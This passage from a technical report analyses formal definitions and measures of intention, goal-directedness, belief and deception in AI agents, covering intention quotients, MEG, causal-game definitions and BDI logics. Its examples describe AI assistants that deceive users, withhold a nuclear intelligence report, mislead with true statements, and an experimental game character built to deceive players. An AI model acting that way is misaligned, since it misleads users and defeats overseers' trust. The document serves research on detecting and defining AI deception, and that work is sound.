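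In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues use three thresholds to interpret these numbers. They draw a conclusion only if the scope is at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more is then evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, including the two-state trace above, the answer is "not enough evidence". Cano Córdoba compares the thresholds to standards of proof, which are stricter in criminal courts than in civil courts that decide on the balance of the evidence. An engineer could represent all three answers in a specification with two labels, one for evidence of intention and one for evidence against it. Both labels would be false when there is not enough evidence.

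### Counterfactual scenarios and the traffic case

When there is not enough evidence, the procedure generates similar scenarios and averages over those too. An expert can propose them by asking, for instance, what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly. A program can instead vary chosen features of the environment within set ranges while keeping the sequence of events the same, or collect all traces within a set distance of the original. This last method needs the least human judgement, but the distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain. Every generated trace must be possible in the model and end in the event. The procedure adds scenarios in batches until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit.

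In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A parked truck had blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, at up to 5 metres per second, and the model has about 120,000 states. The comparison set excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because it would be unfair to judge the car's collision avoidance against that of a car that hardly moves.

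On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18. No driver could have done much to change the outcome in those conditions, so the result was "not enough evidence". The researchers then varied the position and slipperiness of the wet stretch, the pedestrian's readiness to step in front of a car, and whether the truck was there, adding five scenarios at a time. With 6 traces, including the original, the average scope was 0.33. With 21 traces, it reached 0.50 and the quotient was 0.84, which was enough to find the behaviour intentional. This took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

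They also compared three drivers in the same scenario. According to the thesis, the first was designed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore the pedestrian, and the third to be cautious.

| Driver | Traces analysed | Quotient | Scope | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
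| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The scores match the designs, but this is a weak test because the researchers wrote both the drivers and the crash. Cano Córdoba describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and says that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of intent. The scope also depends on which scenarios the investigator includes. Dry roads and clear views give a driver more control, so an investigator who included more icy roads and fewer clear views might never have reached a scope of 0.5.

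The definition of the event also matters. Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as the car and the pedestrian being within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Read literally, a car has hit a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the same lane. The "or" is presumably a mistake for "and".

A more serious problem is that the procedure looks for counterfactuals only when the original trace is inconclusive. Suppose the shop is closed, the truthful assistant answers "closed" and the user stays at home. Answering "open" would have sent her out, so at the moment of answering, both the quotient and the scope for keeping her at home are 1. The final state has a scope of 0, because nothing remains to be influenced, which lowers the scope for the trace to 0.5. This is just high enough for the procedure to find that the assistant was trying to keep her at home, so it stops without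 considering a scenario with the shop open. One such scenario would correct the finding, because the assistant would answer "open" and score 0, lowering the average quotient to 0.5.

### Extensions in the thesis

The thesis brings the measure closer to a specification language by letting the event be any Boolean formula over atomic propositions, such as *collision and not raining*. It also proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, with the same scope. The cautious driver scores 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian and therefore 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian.

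Another addition is a definition of commitment, which many theories treat as central to intention. An agent is committed to an event along a trace if, from some step onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is still open. The outcome is open if the best probability isn't close to 0 and the worst isn't close to 1. This definition is too easy to satisfy because "some step" can be the last one. If a trace ends in a collision, the outcome is no longer open in the final state, so the condition holds there automatically, and any driver who crashes counts as committed to crashing. Fixing the starting step in advance would avoid this.

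### Side effects and false beliefs

The quotient cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect that always occurs with it, because the formula contains no utilities. In the example of Bob's garage fire, burning the garage makes both the insurance payout and the destruction of Alice's car certain, and not burning it makes both impossible. His policy therefore has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 1 for each outcome.

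Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intentional behaviour, partly because they have no access to the agent's beliefs. Bob's score for the car then means he acted as someone who wanted to destroy it would have, which gives an investigator a reason to look further. A low score with a wide scope is more informative, because a capable agent that wanted the car destroyed, and knew how to do it, would not have left the garage alone.

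Counterfactuals could also separate Bob's aim from the side effect if they varied whether he was insured. Suppose Bob would not have lit the fire if his insurance had lapsed. In that scenario his quotient for destroying the car is 0, so his average falls to 0.5. His scope for obtaining the payout is also 0, since the insurer won't pay whatever he does. If the average is weighted by scope, that scenario doesn't count towards the payout, and his quotient for it stays at 1. This resembles a test described by Ward and colleagues, in which an observer checks whether the agent's policy changes once an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that their test gives the same answers as their utility-based definition for an agent that always chooses an optimal policy and departs from the reference policy only to gain by it.

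The car scores 1 whether or not Bob knows it is parked there, because the probabilities come from a model of the real environment and not from Bob's subjective model. A rule against foreseen harm needs to cover oblique intent, which Definition 6 misses, but this score doesn't distinguish harm that Bob foresaw from harm that he didn't.

Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h speed-limit signs as 80. It accelerates to 80 km/h in slow areas and so shows evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba accepts this result because, for other road users, the fault is systematic and "functionally equivalent" to deliberate speeding. That equivalence may be a good reason to recall the car, but it would not help with the shop example, where the label *deceived* has to separate an assistant with the wrong opening hours from one that knows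 the right ones.

The scope threshold causes a different kind of error. The assassin with a 1% chance of hitting may have a quotient of 1, but his scope is only 0.01. The result is therefore "not enough evidence" unless the counterfactual scenarios give him a higher chance of hitting, even though he has direct intent in law.

### Goal-directedness as prediction

A related line of work measures how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's behaviour, one based on the assumption that the agent pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence, and the other on the assumption that it acts at random.

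For a single decision, the first prediction gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents competence. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. MEG uses the β that best fits the agent's behaviour:

- MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

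In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts exactly this behaviour. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for random movement, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

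The intention quotient and MEG can rank the same behaviour very differently. So can a third measure, from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which has the same form as the quotient but different end points:

- GD = (agent's average return − random policy's) / (best return within the agent's capabilities − random policy's)

For mice that are capable of always reaching the cheese, the definitions give these scores:

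| Behaviour | Intention quotient | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from it | 0 | 0.69 | −1 |

A mouse that moves at random has an intention quotient of 0.5, just below the reckless driver's 0.53. The thesis's suggestion to treat a middling quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence is therefore risky. MEG gives random behaviour a score of 0, but it scores a mouse that always avoids the cheese as highly as one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for worse-than-random performance would fix this.

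MEG has the same difficulty with the garage fire. Bob's policy is the only optimal one both for obtaining the payout and for destroying the car, so it gets the maximum score for each. MEG can't always separate means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later target only through a set of variables, the agent scores at least as highly for those variables as for the target. An agent that is goal-directed towards what happens next week is therefore also goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow.

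To compute MEG, an observer needs the agent's policy or a set of its trajectories, the ability to run other policies in the environment, and either a utility function or a set of variables that the agent's utility might depend on. Given only the variables, the method searches for the utility function over them that best predicts the behaviour. The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the variables are its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the relevant variable.

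"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in a small grid world with a cliff and a goal square. The MEG score for the environment's reward fell as the policy became more random. It also fell for optimal policies as the goal area grew, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

### Capability and internal evidence

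An agent can try hard and still do badly. Suppose the best possible policy reaches an event with probability 0.9 and the worst with probability 0.1, but a clumsy agent can reach it with probability 0.5 at most. If the agent achieves 0.5, its intention quotient is 0.5, which counts as "not enough evidence". Measured against its own best, it would score 1. This is why Everitt and colleagues use the agent's capabilities in the denominator of GD.

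They estimate those capabilities from subtasks. For example, they ask a language model to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They separately test how accurately the model can measure a single block, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the full task. Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of their own capabilities, often because the models took too few measurements. The method needs a task that divides into subtasks and a return that defines success, which may be hard to specify for a harm nobody asked for.

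Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grid worlds and compared its moves with optimal ones. They also trained probes, small models that decode information from another model's internal activations, to recover the positions it represented for itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with these rough internal maps. A similar probe might show that the car that misreads signs took the limit to be 80, which its driving alone could not establish.

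Their behavioural tests also show why the choice of target matters. When the grid contained a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who measured only progress towards the goal square would have counted these moves as mistakes and missed the key's influence on them.

### Functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system's general capacity for behaviour that looks intentional. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 4:

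- purpose: the system keeps to a stable objective
- foresight: it anticipates later consequences
- volition: it starts actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment: it persists over time and through interruptions
- coherence: its steps fit its ends

The overall score is the plain average, which is converted to one of five levels. Scores below 1 are level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. In a hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that at that level, a lawyer should have to approve the contracts' key clauses.

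Evaluators observe and score the system's behaviour on planning problems, tool-use tasks and tests that disrupt its plans, so the method needs neither a policy nor a model of the environment. Chiappetta and Mahari call it a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark. They have not yet shown that different evaluators would agree, and a system might behave differently when tested.

The equal weights can also obscure foresight, the ability that matters most for intent. A system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, which is level 3, even though it anticipates none of the consequences of its actions. The separate scores would show this, and Chiappetta and Mahari recommend using them to decide which abilities to restrict. But the test takes no particular outcome as input, so it cannot determine whether the label "intended the harm" applies. If the contract-drafting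 system inserts a clause that ruins a client, its score is the same whether it foresaw the loss or made a mistake.

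## Belief and deception in structural causal games

Whether one agent has deceived another depends on what each of them believes. A structural causal game has variables for events, decisions and utilities but none for beliefs. In their 2023 paper on deception, Ward and colleagues therefore infer beliefs from behaviour. They define deception by combining this notion of belief with the intention test, so that someone who has the game and the agents' policies can work out whether one agent deceived another. Some of the verdicts are questionable, and several depend on which version of the intention test one uses.

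### Belief as acceptance

An agent believes a proposition φ, on this definition, if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would have acted differently on observing φ to be false. The proposition can be any true-or-false combination of variable values, such as "the shop is closed and it is Sunday". To apply the test, one adds a dotted arrow from φ to the agent's decision and works out what the agent would do with this extra knowledge. Let a be the agent's actual action in some setting, a(φ) its action if it had observed that φ is true, and a(¬φ) its action if it had observed that φ is false. The agent believes φ if:

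- a = a(φ)
- a(φ) ≠ a(¬φ)

In the shop game, the assistant always answers "closed" and the user stays in. She would also stay in if she could see that the shop was closed, and she would go out if she could see that it was open. She therefore believes that it is closed. If she could also phone the shop, and did so because she was unsure, her action would match neither of those two, so she would believe neither that the shop is closed nor that it is open. No agent can believe both φ and its negation, because its action would have to equal both a(φ) and a(¬φ), which differ.

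Philosophers call this acceptance, and distinguish it from credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate. The umpire perceives the ball as in and calls it in, but it was out. If balls are equally likely to land in or out, the umpire's credence that this one was in is 0.99. The umpire still makes the same call as if certain, and would have called "out" on observing that the ball was out. By the behavioural definition, the umpire therefore believes that the ball was in. An umpire with a credence of 0.51 who made the same call would count as believing it just as much.

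Acceptance also depends on the payoffs. In the shop game, the user stays in because the shop is closed with probability 0.6. If going to an open shop were worth 2 to her instead of 1, going out would have an expected value of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, against 0.6 for staying in. She would then go out and count as believing that the shop is open, even though she still thought it was probably closed.

Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. For an assistant that profits when the user stays in, it does not matter whether she is 60% or 99% sure that the shop is closed. The definition also makes no claim about what goes on inside an AI system. However, it misses beliefs that do not affect the modelled decision. If the user has a broken leg and would stay in regardless, she does not count as believing that the shop is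 closed, even if the assistant told her so and she firmly believed it.

### The three conditions

The definition of deception formalises Carson's. A signaller S deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision
2. T believes φ, and φ is false
3. S does not believe φ

The umpire does not deceive the player, because the umpire believes the call. A signaller with no view about φ also satisfies the third condition, as in Carson's definition.

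The group's papers differ in how they treat intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) leaves it out and defines only an *incentive* to deceive. At a Nash equilibrium, the signaller has an incentive to deceive the target about a fact if three conditions hold: the signaller has an incentive to influence the target's decision, that incentive would vanish if the target could observe the fact, and the target behaves differently than it would if it could observe the fact.

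One of their examples is an AI that reports on a diamond in a vault and is rewarded for giving exact coordinates, which its human operator cannot interpret, so the operator has to guess whether the diamond is there. The AI has an incentive to deceive in the 2022 sense, although the operator's guess does not affect its reward. Ward and colleagues suggested requiring intention, to distinguish such side effects from deliberate deception. Under the three conditions above, the AI does not deceive the operator, because it would have no reason to report differently if the operator's guess were guaranteed. For the same reason, the terse assistant, which says "closed" only because the answer is short, does not count as deceiving.

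The 2022 paper also distinguished truthful agents, which accurately signal the facts, from honest agents, which accurately signal what they have observed. The mistaken umpire is honest but not truthful. The 2022 paper defined deception in terms of truthfulness, whereas under the third condition, added in 2023, an honest mistake is not deception.

The 2023 paper uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's phrase "intends to bring about", which refers to the best possible outcome of a variable that the agent intends to influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) instead requires that the signaller *intentionally causes* the target's decision. Definition 6 in Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper on intention also uses "intentionally causes" and applies it to one setting at a time. "Intends to bring about" gave the wrong answer about the video recommender's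 sleeping user, and it causes further problems in definitions of deception.

### The war game

The main example in the 2023 paper is a game between a signaller and a target that might attack it. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack.

The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It gets a further 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

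In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The target has no reason to change its policy, because a signaller that always defends is strong nine times out of ten. To see why the signaller always defends, we can compare this policy with the honest one, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The payoffs are from the paper, but the calculations here and in the rest of this section are this report's own.

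| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Honest | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed when strong | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed when weak | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 |

A weak signaller loses 1 utility by defending, because it prefers to retreat, but gains 2 by preventing an attack. The signaller is weak one time in ten, so the dishonest policy gives it 0.1 more utility on average.

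The last row shows the signaller's intention. If the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller, honesty would yield 3.0, more than 2.9. Guaranteeing no attack on a strong signaller would add nothing, because the target does not attack one that defends. The smallest sufficient set of settings therefore contains only those in which the signaller is weak. By Definition 6, the signaller intentionally prevents an attack when it is weak but not when it is strong.

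The target does not attack. It would still not attack if it could see that the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it could see that the signaller was weak. By the behavioural definition, it therefore believes that the signaller is strong, which is false when the signaller is weak. By the same definition, the signaller does not believe that it is strong, because its own action does not depend on its type.

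| | Signaller is strong | Signaller is weak |
|---|---|---|
| It intentionally causes the target not to attack | No | Yes |
| The target falsely believes that it is strong | No | Yes |
| It does not believe that it is strong | Yes | Yes |
| It deceives the target | No | Yes |

The signaller therefore deceives the target only when the signaller is weak, which happens in one game out of ten. The older wording gives the same result. Under that wording, the signaller intends "no attack" in every game, because that is its best outcome whatever its type, and only the false-belief condition limits deception to the games where it is weak.

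The two wordings give different results at another equilibrium of the same game. Suppose the signaller always retreats, and the target attacks only if the signaller defends. The signaller gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. Switching to the honest policy would provoke an attack whenever it was strong, giving it only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A weak signaller retreats under both policies. Under the older wording, it still deceives the target, because the signaller intends "no attack" in general and the target believes it is strong. Definition 6 avoids this result because the signaller retreats to prevent attacks when it is strong, and in those games the target's belief is true.

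The shop game is similar to the first equilibrium. With the truthful policy as the reference, the assistant deceives the user whenever the shop is open, which is in four runs out of ten, but with silence as the reference it has no intention and so never deceives her. The choice of reference policy therefore affects deception as well as intention.

### A signaller's beliefs about itself

A signaller that always defends can see whether it is strong or weak, but by the behavioural definition it has no belief about this. Sahbane and colleagues write that the weak signaller does not believe it is weak. This follows from their definition, but it is a strange claim about an agent that can see its own type. For deception, they need the signaller not to believe it is *strong*, which is also true.

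This oddity causes no problem when the signaller knows the truth. If the signaller observes that φ is false, its actual action is a(¬φ), so it cannot count as believing φ. The third condition therefore never excludes an informed deceiver. The problem arises when the signaller is mistaken.

Suppose the signaller learns its type from a scout whose reports are 99% accurate, and the scout wrongly reports that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends, thinking it is strong, and the target does not attack. The signaller would also have defended if it had known it was weak. Its action does not respond to its type, so it does not count as believing that it is strong. The target has a false belief, and the signaller wanted to prevent an attack, so all three conditions in the older wording are met and the signaller counts as a deceiver. Under Carson's or Mahon's definition, it has not deceived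 anyone, because it believed what it was signalling.

Definition 6 gives the better answer in this case. Always defending still yields 2.9, while an honest signaller that followed the scout's reports would get about 2.77. Guaranteeing "no attack" when the signaller is weak and the scout says so raises the honest policy's payoff to about 2.97, more than always defending yields. When the scout wrongly says "strong", the honest signaller also defends and the target does not attack, so guaranteeing that outcome would change nothing. The mistaken signaller therefore does not intentionally cause it and avoids the label.

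This protection depends on having an honest reference policy. Suppose a user goes out unless someone tells her that the shop is closed. An assistant that profits when she stays in reads an incorrect listing and tells her the shop is closed, but it would have said so whatever the listing showed. Compared with silence, its answer keeps her in every time, including this time, so it intentionally causes her to stay in. Since it also counts as having no belief about the shop, even the newer wording implies that it deceived her.

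A developer who wants to find unreliable assistants could still apply the label to any agent willing to say "closed" whatever the facts, and that may be a reasonable policy. But the label would then mean that the assistant was indifferent to the truth, not that it deceived the user on this occasion.

### False beliefs that the signaller did not cause

Ward and colleagues explain the second condition by saying that the target is *caused* to have a false belief, but the condition requires only that the target has one. The first condition does not require the false belief to be caused either, since it concerns the target's decision and not the belief behind it.

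Suppose a user needs bread and wrongly thinks the shop is closed because she saw an old sign. She can walk to the shop, order a delivery or do without. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if she orders, so it tells her, truthfully, that deliveries are half price today. She orders one. She would have done without bread if there had been no discount, and she would have walked to the shop if she had known it was open.

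This case meets all three conditions. The assistant intentionally caused the order, because if the order had been guaranteed, staying silent would have been just as good for the assistant. The user falsely believes that the shop is closed. The assistant would have mentioned the discount whether the shop was open or closed, so it does not believe that the shop is closed. By the definition, the assistant deceived her about whether the shop was closed, although it said nothing about the shop and may not have known the opening hours.

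The 2022 definition handles this case correctly. It requires that the signaller's incentive to influence the target disappear once the target can observe the fact in question. Here the incentive remains, because the discount still affects whether the user orders on days when the shop is closed. By this definition, the assistant therefore has no incentive to deceive her about the shop. However, the requirement also wrongly excludes a signaller that misleads someone and influences them in some other way with the same action.

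Another repair is to require that the target would not have had the false belief under the reference policy. The assistant would then not count as deceiving the user, because she would still have thought that the shop was closed if it had stayed silent about the discount. The verdict of deception in the war game would stand, because under the honest policy a weak signaller retreats and the target attacks it, so the target would not have the false belief. Requiring the signaller to intend the false belief itself would be more direct, but beliefs are not variables in these games, so the intention test has no variable to hold fixed. One would have to add a variable for the target's belief and specify how it affects the target's decision.

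The repair would not settle how to treat withheld information. In an example from the 2022 paper, an AI in a nuclear command system can reveal or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The AI never wants a launch, and the human wants one only if the report predicts an attack. Each gets 1 for the outcome it wants and −1 otherwise. If an attack is unlikely, the human will not launch without the report, so the AI withholds it.

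Suppose the report predicts an attack with probability 0.3. Withholding it gives the AI an expected utility of 1, while revealing it gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If the human would not launch even when the report predicted an attack, revealing it would also yield 1. The AI therefore intentionally prevents a launch in exactly the cases where the report predicts an attack. The human's false belief that no attack is coming results from the low prior probability, not from anything the AI said.

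The 2023 definition counts this case as deception. The AI would withhold the report even if it knew that an attack was coming, so it does not count as believing that none is coming, and all three conditions hold. Ward and colleagues expected that a definition based on honesty could exclude the case, because the AI does not observe the information it withholds. Chisholm and Feehan might agree that this is deception, since they thought that a person can deceive someone by keeping them ignorant, but Mahon would not. A developer could reasonably want to prohibit the AI's conduct, but "withheld relevant information" would be a clearer label for it than "deceived".

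### Honest messages that go wrong

In another example from the 2023 paper, one submarine sends another the location of a minefield. The message is honest, but noise garbles it, and the second submarine sails into the mines. The receiving crew has a false belief that the sender, having observed the true location, does not share, so only the intention condition can prevent the case from being labelled deception.

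Ward and colleagues say that this is not deception because the sender did not intend the false belief. That intuition is right, but the condition is that the sender intended the *decision*, and the older wording can give the wrong answer about whether the sender did.

Suppose the mines are equally likely to be to the east or the west, noise reverses one message in ten, and the sender gets 1 if the other submarine avoids the mines. The sender intends to influence which way the submarine goes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule determines which direction it intends by comparing "always east" with "always west". Each is safe half the time, so they are equally good and the sender counts as intending both. If the submarine then sails east into the mines because of the noise, the rule implies that the sender intended it to sail east, and the honest sender meets all three conditions for deception.

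Definition 6 corrects this by considering each setting separately. Honest messages keep the submarine safe with probability 0.9, but a sender that always reports "mines to the east" keeps it safe with probability 0.5. The second probability would rise to 0.95 if the submarine were guaranteed to act as it does under honest messages in the setting where the mines are to the west and the message arrives intact. This guarantee is sufficient because 0.95 exceeds 0.9. Also guaranteeing a collision could only lower the sender's utility, so the collision never belongs to the smallest sufficient set of outcomes.

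The spy from the 2024 paper, by contrast, deceives the crew when a false signal leads to a sinking. The spy intentionally causes these sinkings, and the crew wrongly believes that the route is safe, which the spy does not believe. In the accidental sinkings, the crew has the same false belief, but the spy has not deceived them because the spy did not cause their decision.

### True but misleading statements

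None of the three conditions depends on whether the signal is true, so the definition can cover palters (true but misleading statements), such as the assistant's remark on a Saturday afternoon that "plenty of shops round here close at noon". The signal can also be an action, as in the war game, where the signaller deceives the target by defending.

The user correctly infers from this remark that some shops are now closed. But she also concludes that the corner shop is closed, and she stays in. The assistant benefits from her staying in and would have made the same remark whether or not the shop was open. If she would have gone out after a direct answer, the assistant deceived her about the shop.

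Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe a system that works mainly in this way. The system, a character in a text-based role-playing game, infers what a player wants, constructs a false profile with a different motivation, and gives advice suited to that profile. The players in their tests were language model agents. Of the character's successful deceptions, 95.8% relied on misdirection, not outright falsehoods, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of them. The overall effect on the players' behaviour was modest, at 7.3 percentage points.

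The relevant proposition in such cases is often unstated. For the game character, it might be "this advice will help me reach my goal". A player believes this proposition if they follow the advice but would have ignored it had they learned it was unhelpful. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose which propositions to check, beyond the sentences in the conversation. In the shop example, checking only "some shops close at noon" would reveal no false belief.

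### Limits and intent in design

Ward and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it on a continuous scale.

The test misses the belief of the user with the broken leg, and it can also miss beliefs about facts that do not affect any modelled decision. If an assistant falsely tells a user that the shop's owner was born in France, and nothing she does depends on it, then under the definition she does not believe it and the assistant has not deceived her. A developer could expose the belief by adding a decision to the model, such as how she would answer a question about the owner, but the label would then depend on whether somebody had thought to add that question.

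A continuous measure of deception would distinguish a user who is 60% sure from one who is 99% sure, but it would still need a reference policy for comparison. In the war game, the target initially gives the signaller a 0.9 chance of being strong. The signaller always defends, so seeing it defend doesn't change the target's confidence. A measure based on that change would therefore be zero, even when the signaller is weak. Under the honest policy, a weak signaller would retreat and reveal itself, so the target's confidence that the weak signaller is strong is 0.9 higher than it would be under that policy.

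To address the difficulty of identifying intentions, Starace and colleagues instead look at how developers designed the system. Their paper proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on biosafety levels, and uses a version of the three conditions to decide which systems the scheme covers. An outcome counts as intentional if producing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. An evaluator could sometimes establish this from design documents without calculating what the system would do under other policies.

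The scripted assistant gives one fixed reply to every question about shops. It makes no decision, so under the original definition it has no intentions and cannot deceive anyone. But if a developer wrote the reply to keep users at home, the design has a deceptive purpose. Starace and colleagues' approach could then count the script as a deceptive algorithm and hold the developer responsible.

Read literally, however, their translation of the third condition is narrower than the original. They say that a deceptive algorithm does not operate as though φ is true, and add that "its behavior would differ if φ were actually true". The original condition requires only that the signaller does not believe φ, which includes signallers that behave the same way whether or not φ is true. For example, a weak signaller that always defends would also defend if it were strong. The added clause therefore excludes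 the war game, which Ward and colleagues used to explain the definition, and the scripted assistant, whose reply never changes. Dropping the clause would allow the definition to cover both examples.

Assessing intent in the design also gives one answer for the whole system, but a labelling function has to distinguish between runs. The evaluator could settle the intention condition once and have a program check the beliefs in each run. This would give the right result for a signaller whose designer made it always defend in order to prevent attacks, since the target has a false belief only when the signaller is weak.

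It would work less well for trained systems, whose developers may not have chosen the behaviour. Starace and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which several language models strategically misled people, and say that nobody had designed or trained the models to do so. The design documents for such a model would describe a helpful assistant, and an evaluator who relied on them would find no intention to deceive.

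## Logics that take belief and intention as primitives

Ward and colleagues infer what an agent believes and intends from what it does and what it would have done in other circumstances. An older line of research takes belief and intention as primitives. It adds operators for them to a logic, much as temporal logic adds "until" and "at every point", and gives axioms for those operators. Lying and deceiving can then be defined in short formulas. These formulas draw finer distinctions than the causal definition. A program can evaluate them easily if the agent's designer stored its beliefs and intentions as data, but they are much harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour.

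### Belief as truth in every possible world

A possible world is one complete way that things might be. For each agent, the model lists the worlds compatible with what the agent believes, and the agent believes a statement if it is true in every world on the list. An assistant with the right opening hours has only worlds where the shop is open on its list. A user who has heard nothing has both kinds of world on hers, so she believes neither that the shop is open nor that it is closed. If she trusts the answer "closed", the worlds where the shop is open are removed from her list. She then has a false belief, because the shop is open in the actual world, which is no longer on her list.

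In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) write B_a p for "agent a believes p". They adopt the usual axioms, under which an agent never believes a contradiction, believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and is always right about what it does and doesn't believe. The operators can be nested, so B_a B_b p means that a believes that b believes p.

On this account, belief does not depend on action. The user with the broken leg can believe that the shop is closed even though she would stay at home either way, and the signaller that always defends can believe that it is weak. This matches ordinary usage better than the behavioural definition does, but someone has to supply the lists of worlds.

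### Intention as a persistent goal

Some logics treat intention as one more basic operator, while others define it from simpler notions, as *Intention is commitment with expectation* explains. The best-known definition dates from 1990, when Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built intention out of belief, goals and time. An agent has a *persistent goal* of p if:

- it has the goal that p will eventually be true, and believes that p is not true now
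- it keeps this goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p never will be

An agent intends to perform an action if it has a persistent goal of believing that it is about to perform the action and then immediately performing it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle and runs him over by mistake, has not done what he intended, because he did not believe that he was about to kill him.

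This definition can represent a change of aim during a conversation, which Definition 6 can't. Suppose the assistant has a persistent goal that the user believe the shop is closed. She doubts its first answer, so it adds that the staff are stocktaking, and it drops the subject once she is convinced. Persistence depends on the future, which is a drawback for a label. A monitor that has seen only the first answer can't determine whether the assistant will give up the goal too soon. A checker with access to the program has an advantage because it can inspect the rules by which the assistant drops goals.

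Cohen and Levesque wanted agents to be able to foresee a side effect without intending it. In their theory, an agent's goals include whatever it expects to result from its choices, so if Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance and expects the fire to destroy Alice's car, the car's destruction is among his goals. If he learns just before lighting the fire that Alice has driven away, he drops that goal instead of going after the car, so it was not a persistent goal. This solution works only if Bob's expectations change. If he expects the car to burn right up until it does, he keeps that goal until he believes it achieved, so the car's destruction counts as a persistent goal just as the payout does. A label based on persistent goals would therefore count many foreseen side effects as intended.

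Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave intention its own operator, alongside those for belief and desire, in a logic where time branches into many possible futures. *Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides, lists their work beside Cohen and Levesque's as one of the main belief-desire-intention (BDI) frameworks. The designer can choose a separate commitment rule that determines when an agent drops an intention. A "single-minded" agent, for instance, keeps an intention until it succeeds or comes to believe that success is impossible. With a separate operator for intention, a modeler can state that Bob intends the payout and not the car's destruction. However, the modeler has to supply this fact, because the logic does not derive it from Bob's situation.

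### Formulas for lying, bullshitting and deceiving

Sakama and colleagues also treat intention as basic. They write I_a p for "a intends p" and C_ab p for "a communicates p to b", which gives them the following formulas for lying and bullshitting:

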